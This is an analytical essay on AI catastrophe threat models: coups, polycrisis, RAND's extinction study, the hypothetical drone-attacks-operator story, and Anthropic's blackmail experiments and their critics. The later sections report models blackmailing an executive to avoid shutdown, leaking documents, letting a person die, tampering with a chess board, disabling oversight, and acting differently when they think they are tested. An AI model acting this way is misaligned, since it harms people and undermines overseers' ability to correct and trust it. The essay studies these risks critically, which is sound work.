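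Forethought proposes that no single person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that armies should get these weapons from several suppliers. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because otherwise one corrupted model could compromise every supplier's weapons. Each weapon would have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

Some developers and lawmakers have adopted parts of Forethought's proposals. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and requires them to refuse such requests even from Anthropic. This is very close to what Forethought asked for. But Anthropic writes the document and can rewrite it, and it allows for specialised models that don't fully fit the rules. Forethought is largely concerned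 about model versions that outsiders never see.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees who report catastrophic risks at large AI developers. It also requires these developers to submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and financial damage, so a hidden loyalty in a model would not count by itself. Evidence that any army has adopted the proposed limits on command is much harder to find.

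One objection to safeguards is that a leader intent on taking power might remove them. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as contract terms between a company and a government, can't be removed without another party's consent. It also suggests that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so safeguards can work by preventing one. That seems right for opportunists, but removing easy opportunities does little to stop a head of state who has already decided to act and can claim an emergency.

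### Do the obstacles hold?

Forethought acknowledges that all three dangers in its scenarios depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. It defends the scenarios on the grounds that the necessary rules are difficult to write and could take longer to agree on than the technology takes to arrive. This argument justifies cheap preparation now, such as logging and approval rules, but it is a much weaker reason for expensive measures.

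The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that rulers can do without people. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), he agrees that AI offers autocrats a way to avoid choosing between loyal subordinates and competent ones. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years. But Gunitsky argues that, for the foreseeable future, such systems will need engineers and data scientists to run them. On his account, the number of groups in the calculation falls but does not reach zero, and the last group becomes very powerful.

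A plotter who did manage without engineers would still have to trust the AI. In a LessWrong discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one participant points out that anyone who relies on AI to seize power gives the AI a good chance to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect anyone from a plotter who ignored it.

Institutions can also adapt and defend themselves, sometimes for bad reasons. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began to roll it back in 2019. Forethought expects similar resistance to overly loyal AI in armies and ministries, but fears that a war or a pandemic would override that resistance. The Chinese officials could resist because the state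 still needed them, and automation might remove that need.

Rivals may catch up before anyone can exploit a lead. Forethought's figures support this objection. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so less wealthy groups can often match the leaders within one to two years. Forethought replies that the leader could pull away once AI automates AI research. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, puts a 40 percent chance on software improvements alone then delivering three years' worth of progress in four months. A rival four months behind would then be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. This answers the objection only if the estimate is roughly right, and it is a forecast of something with no precedent. Without that acceleration, exclusive access would probably be temporary, and a coup would have to happen quickly.

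### Catastrophe without a plotter

A catastrophe might happen without anyone planning it. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes how AI could cause many smaller harms that make one another worse. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. He makes three claims, which he calls plausible rather than certain: AI will cause several kinds of harm, their interactions will make the total harm much greater than the sum of the separate harms, and the result could permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

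The interactions work mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Suppose automation raises unemployment and inequality, causing unrest that leaves the government less able to deal with cyberattacks. Disinformation then makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong, while the rich, who have private hospitals and gated communities, have less reason to act. Bales compares the strain to Covid in Britain, which at its peaks left the health system with little capacity for anything else.

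This process can also lead to extreme concentration of power. In Forethought's account, someone sets out to seize power. In Bales's, power can accumulate with whoever already has the best AI because institutions have become too weak to intervene, so catching a conspirator would not prevent it.

This makes Bales's account harder to use as a diagnostic. An engineer can check whether one executive controls a model, but no single defence would stop a whole series of interacting harms. Bales also deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse, though he accepts that others could help, for example if a dramatic accident led to careful regulation. His argument therefore can't show whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones. Researchers could still test individual links, such as whether a country's emergency services could handle two large cyberattacks in the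 same month.

The two accounts also have conflicting implications for who should have access to AI. Forethought wants many people to have strong AI so that no small group has it alone, but wide access to AI that helps with hacking or biological weapons would add to the harms that Bales describes. Forethought recognises this conflict and would make most capabilities public but share the dangerous ones only with several trusted bodies, including auditors and both the executive and the legislature. More than one of these bodies would monitor how those capabilities were used.

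## RAND's attempt to describe an AI that kills everyone

Most people would survive the kind of coup Forethought describes, and the smaller disasters that worry Bales need not kill everyone either. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon looked for a way that AI could kill everyone. They didn't expect to find one. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

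### Sceptics in search of a counterexample

The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis, which would take only one convincing scenario. Failing to find one would not prove the hypothesis, because a scenario they hadn't considered might be convincing.

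This is a sensible way for sceptics to work. If people who doubt a danger find a route to it, they probably haven't exaggerated, but they may stop looking too soon. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since hardly any scenario about a machine that doesn't exist could be conclusive.

The RAND team narrowed the task in two ways. It counted only scenarios in which every human died, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough. It also considered only whether AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try, which avoided the long dispute about what goals future AI systems will have. In Shah's terms, the team wrote a risk model without a development model.

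The RAND researchers didn't try to calculate a probability either. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and he doubts that such figures help anyone make policy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a similar complaint that people who offer these odds are giving a gut feeling.

### Three routes to extinction

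The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which many people already regard as threats to the whole species.

The RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland or to raise as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report at length and lists three ways that AI could bring about such a war. A government could give AI a part in the decision, AI could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction.

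The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the survivors would be scattered, with about 100 in a city of a million and usually none in a village of 500, so many might never find one another. A better reason for hope is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach every one. The team couldn't determine whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but they didn't rule it out.

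Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that a large enough release could leave no habitable place on Earth. They called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis." They admitted it was unclear what AI would contribute. Someone would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors.

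The counterexample is therefore incomplete, because the team found a means that could kill everyone but no clear account of how AI would bring it about.

The RAND researchers mostly assessed the routes one at a time, although they acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine several. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. So the three routes together might kill everyone even if none of them would alone.

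### Four things an AI would need

Across the three routes, the team identified four capacities that an AI would need to cause extinction, and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. This list is the most useful part of the study because it replaces a vague fear with smaller questions about systems that exist now. For each capacity, the table gives an example of something people could check.

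| Capacity | A check that is possible now | What makes the check difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing human extinction | Whether auditors can find a harmful goal that someone has planted in a model | A model may behave differently when people test it |
| Control of key physical systems | Which weapons, factories and laboratories carry out an AI's commands without human approval | Owners may keep the answer secret |
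| The ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection | How often models deceive their overseers in tests, and how often the overseers notice | The most successful deception is the least likely to appear in the results |
| The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers | How long a data centre and its power supply would run if the staff stayed at home | Better robots could quickly make the answer out of date |

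Because the AI would need all four, defenders can start with whichever is easiest to deny it. Nobody knows how to guarantee what goals a very capable system will have, but an army can keep AI away from its launch systems without solving that problem.

AI's need for human maintainers looks like the largest obstacle at present. If a pandemic killed most of the people who run power stations and data centres, the team wrote, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down." The AI would stop working before it could reach the isolated survivors. Robots could reduce this need for people, and RAND warns in a separate paper that millions of robots may be one software update away from giving a hostile AI a physical presence.

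Other researchers are also trying to track such capacities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes making the risk of losing control of AI more concrete by watching for earlier signs, such as whether systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown. It repeats the judgement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, that current systems show some of these abilities but not enough of them to escape human control.

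RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on which warning signs are best. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests, and independent evaluators check few of the results.

### What if the AI is already in control?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, replied that the team had answered the wrong question. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. The country surrendered. An AI that took over this way wouldn't need one attack that killed everybody. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any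 length of time.

This objection leaves only one of the four capacities, the objective, as a serious obstacle. An AI already in control would command the physical systems and have little need to hide. It could keep human maintainers at work until it had machines to replace them, and it could reach the last isolated community a century later.

An AI might cause human extinction even without having that objective. The team argued that nobody could release enough of the potent gases by accident, because the work would have to stay hidden from human observers. An AI that ruled those observers wouldn't have to hide anything, and it could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project. People have driven many species to extinction without meaning to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that catastrophic behaviour doesn't require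 hostility towards people.

The historical example doesn't fully support the Observatory's argument. The Dutch army was already losing to a stronger invader when Rotterdam was bombed, and Britain fought on after bombing killed tens of thousands of its people. The Dutch occupation also ended after five years because the Dutch had allies elsewhere. A world ruled by AI would have no outside allies, so the AI might keep control for much longer, but the Observatory's argument requires more or less permanent control.

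A simple model makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that in each year of AI control there is a chance h that the AI causes extinction and a chance r that people regain control. If both chances stay the same from year to year, the probability that extinction comes first is

h / (h + r)

In its purest form, the Observatory's argument assumes that people can never regain control, so r is zero and extinction is eventually certain for any h above zero. But if r is 1 percent and h is 0.1 percent, the probability of extinction is only about 9 percent. And if the AI never does anything that could kill everyone, h is zero and unlimited time makes no difference. The Observatory therefore also has to defend the claims that the AI's control would last and that the AI would eventually have some reason to end humanity or disregard its survival.

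Neither claim follows from loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even if people cannot regain control, the result could be a lasting dystopia or a world in which people no longer matter, instead of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, since people could lose all influence over their future and still live in material comfort. They also warn that evidence for one step of a pathway doesn't automatically support the other steps.

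So the Observatory hasn't refuted the RAND team's claim, which was only about extinction. Its reply is a much stronger objection to reading the study as general reassurance about AI. The team considered only extinction, so it left out a permanent loss of control, which most people would regard as a catastrophe no matter how many people survived.

Vermeer's later work starts closer to the Observatory's scenario. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considers what governments could do about a hostile AI that has already spread around the world. The options include deploying specialised AI against it and shutting down the global internet. He also worked with Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues on *Infinite Potential* (2025), which describes a crisis exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

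### What a failed search proves

The Observatory also complains that the team tried to predict the plans of an AI vastly smarter than themselves, and gave no reason why it would use only three familiar methods. How much this matters depends on how good the team's search was. Their failure to find a way an AI could kill everyone is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found one that existed.

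Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a workable route to extinction exists. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding such a route if there was one, its failure lowers that probability to about 9 percent. If the search had only a 20 percent chance, the probability falls only to 44 percent. Three researchers examining three well-known dangers probably had closer to a 20 percent chance, especially if the adversary would know much more than they do. Like the shipping program with no railway in its model, they could assess only the routes that somebody had thought to include.

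The nuclear result is more robust because it doesn't depend on the team's ability to imagine a clever plan. The team assumed the AI would use every warhead, then asked how many people would survive. A smarter AI could change the answer only by building more warheads or by making the war deadlier in a way the team overlooked, though the team may also have underestimated nuclear winter. This kind of argument sets a limit on what any adversary could achieve with a given means, so planners can rely on it far more than on a report that nobody thought of a way to kill everyone. The study offers no similar limit for pathogens, and it can't offer one for methods nobody has thought of yet.

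People on the other side sometimes argue that a superior mind would surely find some way to kill everyone. This argument is no better as evidence, because no result could count against it, just as no audit could rule out a perfectly hidden loyalty. Failing to think of a defence against superhuman AI is also weak evidence that none exists, because it reflects the limits of a person's imagination. The Observatory concedes that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

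### The case against stopping AI

Vermeer accepts that it isn't absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone, but he opposes shutting down its development. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they care a great deal. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. These would be worth having even if AI never threatened humanity's survival.

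His argument assumes that the benefits are large and that a shutdown would forfeit them. The team's study of routes to extinction supports neither assumption. A temporary pause would only delay many of the benefits, although people who died waiting for a new treatment would never benefit from it. Extinction would end the benefits for everyone, so a person could care deeply about them and still want a pause.

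Whether a pause in AI development is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the extinction risk. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next hundred years. A ten-year pause would lose a tenth of them, so even if only these benefits counted, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by roughly 10 percentage points. If the benefits would last a thousand years, a reduction of about one point would be enough.

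Nobody knows whether a pause would achieve either reduction, and it could increase the danger if less careful developers carried on. Vermeer is right that an uncertain catastrophe doesn't justify every sacrifice. But because he distrusts estimates of the probability, he has little basis for saying the risk is too small to justify a pause.

The Observatory describes RAND's position as "wait and see" and calls it irresponsible, because the report treats two of the three ways AI could start a nuclear war as serious risks. This criticism is unfair to the measures Vermeer recommends on weapons, gases and disease. It is fairer on AI, where he favours safety research and responsible development but names no specific limit on developers. One such limit would be to keep AI systems out of the networks that control nuclear weapons. This would reduce the risk of unauthorised launches and give up very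 little of the benefit he wants to protect.

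## The drone test that never took place and the simulated blackmail tests

RAND's researchers set aside whether an AI would try to harm people. In May 2023, two years before their report, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to have evidence that one might. He told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had to approve every strike. Hamilton said the drone had been trained with rewards for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator who kept forbidding strikes. When the trainers deducted points for attacking the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

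The society put a summary on its website, and extracts spread on Twitter as news of a simulation that had taken place. On 2 June the Air Force denied that any such simulation had happened. "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," its spokesperson said, according to Navy Times (2023). The society corrected its page the same day. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. In *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false as repeated in an Instagram video.

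Hamilton still defended his conclusion. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

### Points for missile sites

Hamilton was right that part of the story needs no experiment. He gave no numbers, but the following invented ones reproduce his logic. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites and the operator forbids strikes on four. The drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and none for a site it leaves alone. The trainers later add a 200-point penalty for killing the operator.

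| What the drone does | Points for sites only | With the penalty for killing the operator | With the penalty, and no strike without an explicit "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator at the start, then strikes every site it can | 100 | −100 | −200 |
| Destroys the tower at the start, then strikes every site it can | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the drone earns points only for destroying sites, the operator's orders deprive it of 40 points, so it scores higher by killing the operator. The 200-point penalty for killing the operator removes that incentive, but not the incentive to destroy the tower. The penalty also works only if it exceeds the points the drone would gain. If the operator forbade 30 strikes instead of four, the drone would gain 300 points by killing the operator and lose 200.

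The designers have a harder task than the drone because they have to think of every unwanted way to score points, and the drone needs to find only one they missed.

The last column depends on a detail that Hamilton left out. Cutting contact helps the drone only if it is allowed to strike without hearing from its operator. If every strike needs explicit approval, a drone that has lost contact can't score any points. Hamilton said that the operator gave the final "go/no go", which sounds like such a rule, and under it neither attack would have gained the drone anything. The most useful question the story raises is what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator, and engineers can check that today whether or not they find the story plausible.

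The table ranks behaviours by score, but a real drone might never discover the highest-scoring one. A system that learns by trial and reward has to happen to try an action before it can learn that the action earns a reward. Somebody would have to build a simulation with an operator and a tower, allow the drone to destroy both, and let it experiment. In Shah's terms, the story has a risk model but hardly any development model.

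Real AI systems do sometimes exploit a badly specified goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which AI agents played against a powerful chess program. Some of them altered the board in their favour, especially when they had been told that normal play couldn't win. This supports the general idea in Hamilton's story, that a system may pursue its goal in a way nobody intended, but it is not evidence that a military drone would attack its own side.

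### When the "if" disappears

Sixteen years earlier, in *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) had described a similar mistake in arguments about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed that many of them begin with a technology that might one day exist and end with a consequence that needs attention now. They drop the "if" along the way, which makes a remote possibility start to look inevitable.

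One of Nordmann's examples is research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is murder. He objects when this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder. Another of his examples is the claim about AI that if machines come to act more and more independently, legislators need to change the criminal law to hold machines responsible.

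Nordmann criticizes people who treat an imagined future as certain. People who shared the drone story went further and thought that an imagined test had already happened.

Nordmann contrasts these arguments with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. People responded by asking whether the trend was real and what might stop it, both of which can be investigated now, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Researchers can treat the drone story the same way by asking what real weapons do when they lose contact.

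Nordmann also thinks people have a limited capacity for ethical concern, and doesn't want them to use it on futures just because nobody can rule them out. But his own judgement of which futures are too remote has held up poorly. He criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for urging people to consider that machines might reach human-level intelligence by 2050, which Nordmann called incredible. Few people who follow AI would call it that now. His complaint about the missing "if" still holds, because people can reason badly about a technology even if it eventually arrives.

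In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's criticism to scenarios in which AI escapes human control. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, along with frequent comparisons between AI and human minds. Few of the papers discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that such a future would require. Bareis and colleagues want more attention to how people build and use AI now, since any later catastrophe would have to start from there.

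That is sound advice, but the review can't show how good the experimental evidence is. It draws on a search of two academic databases in September 2024. Much of the research on whether AI systems deceive or resist their operators appears in preprints and company reports, and several of the best-known experiments came after that search.

### Blackmail in an invented company

Researchers can also build an imagined situation and watch what a model does in it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), an Anthropic study, Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from the leading AI companies this way.

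Each model acted as an email agent at an invented company. According to Lawfare, the model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, and access to the company's email archive. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and that the company would shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. The model could send messages on its own. The researchers counted how often it tried to stop the shutdown by blackmailing Johnson.

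The DeepSeek-R1 rate and the first five rates in the table come from the technology news site VentureBeat, except the Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, which comes from *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. The last three rates come from Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*. They are from adapted versions of the test and aren't strictly comparable with the others.

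| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 1% (adapted test) |

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, had blackmail rates of 80 percent and 1 percent. Either the models differ a great deal or the adapted test was much less likely to produce blackmail. Either way, a headline rate of 96 percent is weak evidence about language models in general.

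The researchers also tested the goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. They gave some models a goal that clashed with the company's new direction but did not threaten to replace them. In another version, a newer model with the same goal would replace them, so their goal was not at risk. Either a threat or a goal conflict was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a separate scenario about a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time, even without a threat. In a deliberately extreme version, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die.

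Direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. That is a large improvement, but breaking such a rule more than a third of the time would still be unacceptable in an employee. Wright told VentureBeat that no person or program checked the agent's output in the tests, and that such checks remain viable safeguards.

Those checks are the defence missing from this threat model. The agent has an advantage because it can read everybody's mail and write to anybody. A company can quickly find out whether its own agents can do both. Anthropic's researchers recommend human oversight of irreversible actions, access only to the information a task requires, and monitoring of the agent's reasoning as it works. These measures would also guard against an agent that merely makes mistakes.

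### Did the models think it was real?

In another version, the researchers asked models to judge whether they were in a test. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs it judged to be real and 6.5 percent of those it judged to be tests. The obvious explanation is that models behave better when they think someone is testing them, which would mean that safety tests underestimate the danger.

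But the researchers didn't randomly assign whether Claude concluded that the situation was real. A model already reasoning towards blackmail may be more likely to write that the situation is real, in which case the stated belief doesn't cause the behaviour.

The two rates are also hard to reconcile with the main result. If a share s of the runs falls into the "real" group, the overall blackmail rate in percent is

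55.1s + 6.5(1 − s)

This is at most 55.1 for any s. Claude Opus 4 reached 96 percent in the main test. If both tests used the same model, then asking it to consider whether the situation was real, or some other difference between the versions, seems to have prevented a lot of blackmail. Behaviour that varies this much after a small change in the set-up is a poor basis for predicting what an agent would do in a real company.

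A better experiment would vary how artificial the scenario looks and assign the versions at random. Researchers could then measure how much signs of a test change a model's behaviour, without relying on what the model writes about its own beliefs.

### Few choices and a familiar plot

The models had few alternatives to blackmail. NDTV reports that an earlier test of Claude Opus 4, which produced blackmail in 84 percent of runs, let the model choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the later study in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They argue that its scenarios made harm the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given.

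Anthropic's researchers don't dispute this. Fox 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* quotes their explanation that models chose harm "when we closed off ethical options". They point out that in a real company a model could try many other things first, such as arguing its case. They designed the study as a stress test, which deliberately starts from a bad situation.

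The study therefore measures only one of the two numbers that a company needs. The rate of blackmail in ordinary use is roughly

(how often such a situation arises) × (how often the model then chooses blackmail)

If one agent in a million ever found both a threat to its goal and a secret to exploit, a 96 percent blackmail rate would mean about one case per million agents. There would be far more cases if companies routinely gave agents everyone's mail and told them about their replacement. The study doesn't estimate how often agents would face this situation, which depends mostly on how companies configure them.

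The plot also resembles a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and a secret that could be used to cancel the deadline. Language models learn from many such stories, and Uuk and colleagues say that role-playing remains a possible explanation for the results. Even if the agent was role-playing, it wouldn't be harmless, because an executive who received the threat would have the same problem. Role-playing matters more for estimating how often such threats would occur, since few real mailboxes contain this combination of events.

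When the study appeared in June 2025, its researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. Lynch added that permission barriers largely prevented current systems from taking such actions. A year later, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

### What went wrong with talking apes

Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They compare research like Anthropic's with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978, many researchers thought people would soon be able to talk to apes.

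Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace had started as an enthusiast, and his negative results ended most of the funding.

Summerfield and colleagues blame hype, researchers who badly wanted a particular answer, reliance on striking anecdotes, and failure to state what a more boring explanation would predict. They see similar problems in research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They say they want stricter methods because they take the danger seriously.

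Some researchers distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. In one experiment, the experimenters told models to achieve their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. Some models then took unethical action, such as disabling an oversight mechanism. This shows capability but is weak evidence of propensity, because the models had more or less been ordered to behave that way.

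Summerfield and colleagues also question how researchers use a model's written reasoning. In one study, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models frequently switched to the suggested answer, but their reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. So the written reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. This weakens some of the most quotable evidence from the blackmail tests. For example, Grok 3 Beta wrote that its plan was "risky and unethical", but that remark doesn't establish why it chose blackmail.

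Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to *Lessons from a Chimp*, but *Agentic Misalignment* avoids some of the faults that paper describes. Lynch and colleagues counted outcomes across 16 models, varied the conditions and released their methods so that others could repeat the tests. Anthropic also published a very bad result for its own model. Hype is harder to avoid, and Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, led with the highest figure, as most readers would expect of a news story.

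The study is weaker on alternative explanations. If the model is only continuing the story that the emails suggest, blackmail should become rare when the same two facts are buried among thousands of dull messages. If the model is protecting its goal, the dull messages should make little difference once it has found the facts. An experiment could compare the two predictions fairly easily. Terrace had to spend long hours going through videotapes, but a researcher can run a language model thousands of times with small changes to the scenario.

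### The same scenarios in 2026

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about a way of prompting models to reason through ethical problems, repeats Anthropic's blackmail and espionage scenarios. Before running them, the researchers predicted that their prompts would reduce harmful behaviour. They also wrote down that if the models did nothing harmful even without the prompts, they would conclude that these scenarios couldn't measure any improvement.

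Every model clearly refused to take part in the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the length limit cut off some answers, but what the models had written by then read like a refusal. The researchers conclude that a real test will need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

The result is encouraging, but it has at least two explanations. Developers may have made their models less willing to do harm in general. Or the models may have learned to handle only this scenario, which had been public for a year and reported around the world. Researchers would need to test the models on a new scenario to distinguish between these explanations.

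Repeated refusals also can't show that the true blackmail rate is zero. If a model refuses in all of 100 independent runs, the data are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent. That would be a great improvement on 96 percent, but still alarming for an agent that often faced the same situation.

### Nineteen studies, none with high external validity

Uuk and colleagues place the blackmail study among 19 recent studies of how AI might escape its developers' control. They list eight properties that published threat models treat as important for loss of control, then assess how well each study shows that AI systems have them. Some studies cover several properties, so there are 25 assessments.

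Three of the authors rated every assessment on construct validity (whether the test measures the intended property), content validity (whether it covers the whole property) and external validity. For each type of validity, they could call the evidence "reasonable", advise caution or judge the evidence insufficient. They then combined the ratings into a verdict for each property.

| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Verdict |
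|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without close direction | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that worked well in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a badly specified reward, as Hamilton's drone does | 2 | Weakly plausible |
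| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve an end | 7 | Weakly plausible |

They judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that there is evidence for it but the evidence has serious limitations. They warn against reading the phrase as a low probability. They don't calculate how the eight properties might combine, because nobody has a tested model of that.

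None of the studies has high external validity. The raters advised caution in 24 of the 25 assessments and judged the evidence insufficient in the remaining one. Most of the tests took place in artificial settings.

The scores involve a lot of judgement. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of them. They gave three different answers on only one of the 75 scores, which concerned the blackmail study. One rater thought the study was a reasonable measure of strategic deception, one advised caution and one called it insufficient. Stricter scoring would reduce most of the verdicts to "speculative". More generous scoring would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible" and move situational awareness from implausible to weakly plausible.

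All three raters list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI training in 2023. They also chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, which favours striking results. Both facts should, if anything, have made the evidence look stronger, so the raters' cautious verdict is more convincing.

Their scoring rule, however, gives a study a "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" verdict if it gets "reasonable" on any two of the three kinds of validity, even if external validity is not one of them. One study of situational awareness earned its verdict this way. Several of the studies that found a dangerous property had reasonable construct validity but fell short on both content and external validity. They could have earned "highly plausible" by covering more of the property, without making the setting any less artificial. Readers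 who care mainly about real deployments should therefore look at the external validity scores separately.

The evidence is also old for such a fast-moving field. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and assessed only models released by the middle of that year, so their conclusion doesn't establish what 2026 models would do.

Better experiments could close part of the gap, but Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. A laboratory can't release a model onto other people's computers to see whether it spreads. Weak evidence should therefore not be treated as either reassurance or confirmation, since a threat model doesn't become more or less plausible because its decisive test would be too dangerous to run.

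Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic test environments, independent evaluators, and systems for monitoring AI in use and reporting incidents. They admit that incident reports are also limited, because in the most severe cases people might not detect the loss of control or might be unable to recover from it.

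## Rehearsing an AI crisis with officials

Even a perfect test of an AI model would not show what a government would do if AI agents escaped human control. RAND studies this question with a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". One of them, Robot Insurgency, is the exercise about rogue AI agents that Vermeer worked on with Smith and colleagues.

The team ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It lasts two hours and requires no preparation. It takes 10 to 16 players, who act as members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions, and note-takers record the discussion.

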